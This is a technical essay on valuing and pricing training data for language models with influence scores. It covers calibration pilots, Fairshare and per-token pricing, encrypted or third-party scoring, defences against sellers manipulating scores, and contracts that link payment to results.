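Before a sale, the buyer may have only a sample of each dataset. Zeng and colleagues proved that the error in the weights shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The guarantee weakens when the datasets' gradients nearly duplicate each other, which is when the correction matters most. In practice, larger samples didn't always help. The correction's advantage in Danish disappeared when Zeng and colleagues used 64 examples from each dataset. They attribute this to the other languages outweighing the signal from Danish.

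A buyer that doesn't have to purchase everything at once can buy the best-scoring dataset, retrain, and score the rest again. The new gradients and curvature then account for what the model has just learned. In the ten-point example, after the buyer has bought ten copies of 2, another ten copies score zero, whereas their predicted reduction under the original scores would still be 2.0. The second purchase would actually raise the loss by 0.056. The new score doesn't reflect that harm, but it no longer gives the buyer a reason to buy.

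Xu and colleagues bought breast cancer datasets in sequence and found that choosing by score beat random choice most consistently when many labels were wrong. They note that with diminishing returns, buying the best item each time would normally guarantee a good result, but only if no dataset does harm, which can't be assured in an open market.

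## Calibrating the score and deciding what to pay

A buyer can rank datasets using a score in any unit. To judge a price, though, the buyer needs to estimate how much the data will lower the loss and how much money that reduction is worth. Many published formulas omit the factors needed to convert the score into a loss reduction. Even with those factors restored, the estimate has errors that the buyer can measure only by doing test runs.

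### What the formulas leave out

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models*, score an example by its gradient dot product and present this as an approximation to the fall in loss after one training step. They drop the learning rate in their proof because it is the same for every example. At their fine-tuning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the dot product is 50,000 times as large as the one-step fall in loss. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ALinFiK*, also drop the learning rate because they consider it small enough to treat as a constant.

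Xu and colleagues average their score over a dataset's examples, so besides correcting its sign, the buyer has to multiply it by $k/n$, the number of new examples divided by the number of old ones. They call the score "scale-agnostic" and leave calibration to the user.

Like LESS, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* divides each score by a measure of the gradient's length, and no single factor can undo that.

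The score can still be several times too large or too small after every factor is restored, because of damping, overlap between examples and the length of the run. The same study, from October 2026, shows that scores can rank examples well and still be far off on the size of their effect. The researchers scored 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by how much each supported a small language model's preference for grammatical sentences on 15 points of English grammar. For each point, they set aside direct examples, removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, and retrained the model.

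They trained 270 models with different groups removed. Removing the high-scoring sentences always lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. But the extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points for the same number of sentences, and they caution that the experiment doesn't show the scores predict the size of the effect.

### Running a pilot

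A pilot measures how large the real gains are for a given score. The buyer takes a few groups of examples with scores spread across the whole range, including some below zero. It trains the model with each group and without it, then fits a straight line to the results:

$$\text{realised loss reduction} = a + b \times \text{score}$$

The slope $b$ converts scores into expected reductions in loss. The intercept $a$ is the expected reduction for a dataset with a score of zero. It will often be negative if the "without" runs train on old data for the same number of steps, because the reduction then measures how much more the new data lowers the loss than the old data does.

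The numbers in this pilot are invented. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

| Group | Score | Realised loss reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.010 | −0.0037 |
| B | 0.000 | 0.0003 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| D | 0.020 | 0.0071 |
| E | 0.030 | 0.0129 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of zero, so another dataset with a score of 0.020 should lower the loss by about 0.008. If the errors are normally distributed, the scatter around the line gives a 95% prediction range of about 0.003 in either direction.

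The spread of the scores matters as much as the number of groups. If $\sigma$ is the typical scatter around the line and $s_i$ is the score of group $i$, the standard error of the slope is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

The standard error of the slope here is 0.027. If the scores were a quarter as far apart, with the same scatter, it would be 0.107, and the buyer could hardly tell whether the slope was 0.2 or 0.6. Piloting only the most promising datasets is therefore a mistake, because their scores would be close together.

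A slope below 1 may mean that the formula exaggerates every gain or that the scores are noisy. When scores are noisy, the highest among many candidates is usually high partly by luck. The fitted slope allows for this as long as the candidates resemble the pilot groups. If the slope can't be distinguished from zero, the score is no help, and the buyer would do better to train on a sample of each dataset.

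The pilot groups should be about as large as the planned purchase. In the ten-point example, the true gain is 83% of the summed score for one copy of the point at 2, but only 6% for thirty copies. A slope from a pilot with 1,000 examples would therefore overstate the gain from buying 100,000 of the same kind. If the seller offers only a small sample, the buyer can use its own held-back data to run pilots at two or three sizes and see how quickly the slope falls. The slope also applies only to the model, evaluation set and training schedule used in the pilots.

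*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* is a good example to follow when designing a pilot. Each retrained model started from the same parameters as the model it was compared with, saw the remaining data in the same order, and was tested after the same number of passes. The researchers repeated every comparison with five sets of starting parameters. If a removal had no effect, all five differences would point in the predicted direction only one time in 32, or about 3%. With four sets, the chance would be one in 16, or about 6%, so five is the smallest number that can pass the usual 5% threshold with this test.

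They also calculated the scores with one set of test sentences and measured accuracy on another. This matters to a buyer because data chosen to fit particular test cases can improve results on those cases more than on the rest of the buyer's work.

Calibration can take a lot of compute. The grammar study used about 5,700 GPU-hours, or 21 hours per model, even though its models had only 67 million parameters. Testing five groups and a baseline with five seeds each takes 30 runs. Piloting on a smaller model saves money, and the study cites earlier work showing that training data affects small and large models in correlated ways. That correlation supports reusing the small model's ranking, but it doesn't show that the slope is the same for the large model.

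### An invented price calculation

Suppose the buyer values each 0.01 reduction in loss at $100,000. The dataset with a score of 0.020 has an expected reduction of 0.008, so it is worth $80,000. With an error of 0.003 either way, the reduction could range from 0.005 to 0.011, which is worth $50,000 to $110,000.

The buyer then subtracts the cost of using the data. If cleaning it and the extra training cost $15,000, the most the buyer should pay is $65,000, with a range of $35,000 to $95,000. The subtracted cost excludes training that would have happened anyway and any pilot the buyer has already paid for, although the cost of a pilot matters when deciding whether to run one.

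| | Low | Expected | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss reduction | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Value | $50,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |
| Value after $15,000 of costs | $35,000 | $65,000 | $95,000 |

At $65,000 the buyer only breaks even on average, so this is a ceiling, and a sensible opening bid would be lower. The ceiling drops if the buyer can get the same improvement for less. A buyer who could lower the loss by 0.008 with $40,000 of extra training on its own data has no reason to pay $65,000 for someone else's data.

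More seeds are worth paying for only if they could change the decision. If the seller wants $20,000 or $150,000, the buyer can already decide. At $60,000, a narrower range could save the buyer from a loss of $25,000.

The figure of $100,000 per 0.01 reduction in loss is usually the least certain part of the calculation. A buyer can estimate it from what earlier reductions cost or from the extra revenue that followed them. Halving it lowers the data's estimated value from $80,000 to $40,000, whereas the error in the score changes that value by less than 40% in either direction.

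### When lower loss is not worth a fixed amount

The calculation assumes that every 0.01 reduction in loss is worth the same. Zhang, Li and colleagues use this linear rule in their experiments but also describe cases where it doesn't fit.

A benchmark or contract may pay only when a model passes a threshold. Suppose a customer will pay $200,000 if the loss falls by at least 0.010 and nothing otherwise. The invented pilot gives a 6.5% chance of reaching that level, so the dataset is worth about $13,000 before costs. Under the linear rule, the same estimate made the dataset worth $80,000. When neither of two datasets is likely to reach the target alone but both together are, the pair can be worth much more than the sum of their separate values.

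In medicine, the harm from a few wrong examples may outweigh many small improvements. For this case, Zhang, Li and colleagues assume a small reward with probability $v$ and a large loss with probability $1 - v$, where $v$ is the data's value on a scale from 0 to 1. With a reward of $100,000 and a loss of $5 million, the purchase breaks even only if $v$ is at least 0.98. A buyer needs expert checks of the data to estimate this probability, because an influence score mapped to the range from 0 to 1 is not the probability that the data is safe.

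Buyers whose model has several jobs add up the value of the change in loss on each job. Suppose a dataset lowers the loss on coding by 0.010 and raises it on medical questions by 0.002. A buyer who values a change in medical loss five times as much as the same change in coding loss should expect no net gain. An average over all test cases would hide this unless it used the same weights.

A buyer who cares about correct answers can also score the data with a loss that follows accuracy more closely. Accuracy itself has no useful gradient, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every answer the same. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* replaces it with

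$$-\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \log p(\text{right}) - \log p(\text{wrong})$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. The gradient on each test case is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$. That weight is 0.05 when the model strongly prefers the right answer, with $m = 3$, and 0.95 when it strongly prefers the wrong one, with $m = -3$. Cases the model already handles well therefore have little effect on the score.

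The pilot can test whether loss tracks the skill without extra training. The buyer measures the loss and the skill on every pilot model, then fits a separate line for each against the score. If the loss falls steadily as the score rises but the number of correct answers doesn't rise steadily too, the price should depend on the number of correct answers.

### Fairshare pricing

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Zhang, Li and colleagues built an economic model of a data market in which sellers set prices first and buyers then choose what to buy. Each buyer converts the scores into *utility*, its benefit in money or some other unit, and picks the combination of datasets within its budget that has the largest utility minus price.

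A buyer's *maximum willingness to pay* for a new dataset is the smaller of two amounts:

$$\text{MWP} = \min(\text{extra utility from the dataset},\ \text{money left in the budget})$$

The extra utility is the gain over the best combination the buyer could purchase without the new dataset, so overlap with other purchases lowers it. If the dataset adds $65,000 of utility but the buyer has only $50,000 left, the maximum payment is $50,000. The printed formula doesn't allow for cancelling another purchase to free up money, although the paper's algorithm does.

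Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the seller's most profitable price, which they call *fairshare*, always equals the most that some buyer would pay. If one buyer would pay up to $65,000 and another up to $40,000, the seller earns the most by charging both $40,000, for a total of $80,000. If the second buyer would pay at most $30,000, the seller would earn more by charging $65,000 and selling one copy.

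The model assumes that everyone, including the sellers, can see how much each dataset is worth to each buyer. A buyer should be wary of revealing this to sellers, because with one buyer and one seller, the fairshare price is the smaller of the buyer's utility and its budget. A buyer with enough money therefore pays the full value of the data and gains nothing.

They argue that paying this price is still best for the buyer in the long run, because underpaid sellers leave the market. The proof requires the buyer to value future gains highly enough:

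$$\delta \ge \frac{1}{1 + L \times \text{buyer's smallest expected gain per purchase}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight the buyer gives to next period's money compared with this period's, and $L$ describes how quickly sellers leave when prices fall. If the buyer gains nothing from a purchase, the proof requires $\delta$ to be at least 1, which excludes any such buyer who discounts the future. The proof covers buyers whose budgets are smaller than the value of the data, as in the paper's example, where the utility is 2 and the budget is 1.

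The simulated markets had two buyers, ten sellers and 100 rounds. In each round, a seller stayed in the market with a probability equal to the price it got divided by the fairshare price. A seller paid half the fairshare price would have a 3% chance of remaining after five rounds. Fairshare pricing gave sellers the highest profits over time and gave the richer buyer the highest total utility. Across the values of $\delta$ tested, it overtook the alternatives for that buyer after 32 to 44 rounds. The poorer buyer did better with low prices at first, even though its budget covered 90% to 95% of the value of everything on sale.

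These results depend on the assumption that low prices drive sellers away. That is plausible for people who write training examples for a living, but much less plausible for a single purchase such as a bankrupt company's archive.

The quality of the scores is a separate problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the gradient dot product with the measured change in loss after one training step on each example. The Spearman correlation was 0.54 for MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.42 for PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. The two should agree almost perfectly for a small enough step of plain gradient descent, so the step may have been large or the measurements noisy. These correlations also don't include the further errors that a full fine-tuning run would add.

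Models trained on data chosen by the two methods nevertheless performed similarly. Where the correlation was lower, their performance differed at first, but the gap narrowed as the buyers purchased more data. Some narrowing is expected, since two selections from the same pool share more examples as they grow.

### Paying by the token

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, which Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) published in April 2026, starts from the volume of data and adds a premium for quality:

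$$\text{price} = \text{base price per token} \times \text{number of tokens} \times (1 + \beta V)$$

The number $V$ combines four measures, including an influence score, and runs from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the largest premium. At a base price of $2 per million tokens and $\beta = 1$, a dataset of 500 million tokens costs between $1,000 and $2,000, depending on $V$.

This formula never gives a price of zero, so the buyer pays at least the base price even for data that would make its model worse. Sellers can also benefit from padding their data. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, a seller who copies every document once never gets a lower total price, even if the copying reduces $V$ from 1 to 0. Removing duplicates before counting tokens prevents the simplest form of padding.

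The evidence for the method comes from very small tests. For each of three kinds of text, the researchers trained a simple logistic regression, as a stand-in for a language model, on 12 examples divided among four sources. They estimated each source's value by training the stand-in with and without that source. The estimates had an average Spearman correlation of 0.986 with the "realised" gains, but those gains came from the same stand-in and the same definition of value. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that this tests the method's internal consistency and not its usefulness for a real language model.

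The influence scores had a correlation of −0.932 with the same gains. The paper tentatively attributes this to the tiny sample and errors in the Hessian. A sign mismatch is a simpler explanation, because the printed influence formula estimates the change in loss, which is negative for helpful data, while the gains are positive. Hessian errors also seem less likely because a logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has an unusually well-behaved Hessian. If the signs are reversed, the influence scores raise the combined score of harmful data.

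The method estimates the gain on a large model by multiplying the gain on the small model by the ratio of the small model's size to the large model's, raised to the power 0.28. If the large model is 1,000 times the size of the small one, its estimated gain is 14% of the small model's. The researchers describe 0.28 as a default that needs more testing. A pilot on the buyer's own model would provide a measured exponent to use instead.

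Pan and colleagues propose dividing a fixed sum among the selected examples in proportion to their scores. The missing learning rate doesn't affect each example's share, because it cancels out. But the rule doesn't determine how large the sum should be, and Pan and colleagues say that using their scores to set prices needs further research.

### Scoring a preview sample

The simplest way to score data before buying it is to ask for a random sample. If the scores of single examples have a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $m$ examples has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$. Suppose the true average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With 400 examples, the standard error is 0.01, which is half the average. With 10,000, it is 0.002. This sampling error is in addition to the errors in the scores themselves.

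Samples are less reliable when a few examples hold most of the value. In *Sell Data to AI Algorithms Without Revealing It*, Yang, Gao and Zheng (2025) found that a minority of texts in a simulated book market improved a language model and the majority made it worse. If 1% of a dataset's examples are valuable, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

The seller should not choose the sample. Before the buyer picks examples at random, the seller can publish a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the whole dataset. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes doing this with a Merkle tree, which combines the codes for single documents in pairs until one code, the commitment, is left. Changing any document changes the commitment. To show that a document belongs to a dataset of a million documents, the seller needs to provide only about 20 other codes. After the sale,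 the buyer can recalculate the commitment to check that it received the same data.

### Scoring encrypted data

A seller who won't release even a sample can use the encrypted calculation of Xu and colleagues. The buyer encrypts its model and the vector $v$ (the inverse Hessian times the evaluation gradient), the seller encrypts its data, and the two jointly calculate the score. Both know the number of examples, their format and the number of classes.

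By default, both sides also learn the score, which weakens the buyer's position if the seller can guess what a given score is worth. Revealing only whether the score meets a threshold avoids this, but the buyer has to set the threshold in advance. In the invented example, if the seller asks $60,000, the data must lower the loss by 0.0075 to cover the price and the $15,000 of costs. Dividing by the slope of 0.4 gives a threshold score of 0.01875.

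Repeated questions undo some of this protection, because ten yes-or-no answers with well-chosen thresholds can narrow the score's possible range about a thousandfold. Xu and colleagues also warn that someone who sees many scores could in theory reconstruct the data or the model. They assume that both sides follow the procedure honestly, though either may be curious about the other's data.

Yang and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption*, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Their Trustworthy Influence Protocol adds a broker and has four steps:

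1. The buyer calculates its evaluation vector, compresses it, encrypts it and sends it to the broker.
2. The seller calculates a compressed gradient for each example, encrypts it with the buyer's public key and sends it to the broker.
3. The broker calculates the encrypted dot products without being able to read either side's numbers.
4. The buyer decrypts the scores with its secret key.

Only the buyer learns the scores, which is better for bargaining. Helpful data gets a negative score, so the buyer has to reverse the sign. The seller needs the model's parameters to calculate gradients, so the protocol suits buyers who start from a public model, but not a laboratory that keeps its model secret.

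The protocol also relies on the broker not to pass the seller's encrypted gradients to the buyer, who could read them because they are encrypted with the buyer's key. The buyer could also learn the gradients by requesting enough scores. For GPT-2, Yang and colleagues compress each gradient to 384 numbers, so scores from 384 well-chosen evaluation vectors would reveal every number. Sellers can limit this risk by restricting the number of requests and releasing only the total score for a dataset.

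Encryption itself does little damage to the scores. On three models, the encrypted scores correlated with the unencrypted ones at 0.97 to 1.00, although, judging by the running times, the GPT-2 test covered only 21 examples. Each example took about 0.15 seconds, so 100,000 examples would take a little over four hours.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the scores predict a real gain, using 1.29 million discharge records from 54 hospitals. In each of 50 simulated markets, one hospital wanted to predict which patients would be readmitted, and ten others offered 2,000 records each. The scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the realised benefit. But that benefit came from training only the last part of a small network for one pass. This stays close to the conditions that influence functions assume, so the correlation could be much weaker for a long fine-tuning run.

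A buyer who hasn't chosen a model yet can't calculate an influence score. *Dataset-to-Dataset Evaluation Before (and Without) Sharing Data* instead offers an encrypted way to measure how different two datasets are. Its results have a correlation above 90% with those of the unencrypted version, which shows that the encryption works. But a difference between datasets can be good or bad for the buyer.

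### Scoring by a third party

A platform that both sides trust can calculate scores without encryption. ALinFiK, a method from Pan and colleagues, reduces computation by calculating gradient dot products for only a sample of the data. It then trains a small language model (110 million parameters) to predict those scores from the text, and uses that model to score the rest.

To test it, they added 5,000 science-fiction examples beginning with the word "Howdy!" to 52,000 ordinary instructions. The buyer wanted a model that would write science fiction when given that word. The 5,000 examples that ALinFiK scored highest included between 3,035 and 3,753 of the added ones, depending on the buyer's model, while a random selection included 439. The distinctive opening word makes this test easy for a program that reads the text, and useful examples in a real dataset rarely have such an obvious marker.

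In a more realistic test, a model was retrained five times without the tenth of a Wikipedia collection that ALinFiK rated most valuable. Its average loss was 0.0019 higher than after removing a random tenth. At the invented rate of $100,000 per 0.01, that difference would be worth about $19,000.

Pan and colleagues report that scoring took 12 minutes and 1.8 gigabytes of memory for every model they tried. One of those models had 8 billion parameters, which alone would fill 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the figures probably leave out the gradient calculations on the sample. A buyer should budget for those separately. The small model's prediction errors add to the errors in the original scores, so the pilot should use the final predicted scores.

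The table compares what each side gives up before a sale.

| Method | What the seller reveals | What the buyer reveals | Who sees the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview sample | The sample | Nothing | The buyer |
| Xu and colleagues | Size and format of the data | How many examples it wants | Both sides, or neither if they reveal only yes or no |
| Yang and colleagues | Number of examples | The model's parameters | The buyer |
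| Pan and colleagues | The data, to the platform | The model and test cases, to the platform | The platform and both sides |

Yang and colleagues point out that an intermediary requires the buyer and seller to trust the platform instead of each other. The seller has to believe the platform won't leak the data, and the buyer has to believe the scores are accurate. A platform that earns a commission on each sale also has a reason to make data look valuable.

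*ZK-Value* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Buyers and sellers publish commitments to their datasets, and the platform publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the scores follow from those datasets without revealing the data. The proof rules out a false calculation, but it can't show that the score predicts the buyer's gain. The paper's method also measures value by similarity between examples instead of by influence.

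### Manipulated scores

Once payment depends on a score, sellers have a reason to raise it without improving the data. They can add duplicates to increase the volume, or material that resembles the buyer's test cases. They can also have one dataset scored and deliver another. In Yang and colleagues' encrypted protocol, the seller calculates its own gradients, and none of the four steps checks that they come from real data.

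Published tests of manipulation are limited. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* duplicated noisy text in an artificial market with five sources. Ranking by volume promoted the noisy source, while the combined score kept the original source in first place. The test covers only one simple trick and checks the ranking rather than the price.

Keeping the evaluation data private is the most important precaution, because a seller who doesn't know the test cases can't easily write data to match them. Published benchmarks don't offer this protection. The buyer should also keep a second set of test cases that it never uses for scoring. If a dataset lowers the loss on the scoring cases but not on the second set, the seller may have tailored it to the scoring cases, or it may be too narrow.

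The buyer can also inspect random samples for duplicates, wrong answers, passages copied from public tests and documents the seller had no right to sell. A very high score is a reason to look more closely. The contract should identify the exact dataset the buyer scored. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) presents an encrypted payment system that guarantees the buyer pays for the same data it valued.

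### Paying partly on results

Linking part of the price to the measured gain protects the buyer against manipulation and honest errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe a royalty version of their market, in which the seller receives a share of the value the data later creates. They recommend it for buyers who are unsure how the model will turn out or can't afford the full price in advance.

In the invented example, the buyer could pay $20,000 on delivery plus $5,000 for each 0.001 of measured loss reduction, for an expected total of $60,000. The table compares the buyer's gain or loss under this arrangement and under a fixed price of $60,000, after the $15,000 of costs.

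| Loss reduction | Result with a fixed price | Payment linked to results | Result with linked payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −$25,000 | $45,000 | −$10,000 |
| 0.008 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.011 | $35,000 | $75,000 | $20,000 |

The linked payment cuts the buyer's loss in the bad case by more than half, but it also reduces the buyer's gain in the good case. A seller who knows the data is poor would be less likely to accept these terms, so the buyer learns something about the data from whether the seller accepts.

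An error of 0.003 in the measured loss reduction would change the payment by $15,000, so the contract should specify the training schedule, the number of seeds and the baseline, including any other purchased data it includes.

The buyer also has a reason to report a small gain, and the seller can't check the result without seeing the private test cases. The buyer can publish a commitment to those test cases before the sale, which prevents it from switching later to cases that show a smaller gain. A neutral auditor can then run the agreed comparison and tell the seller only the final number.
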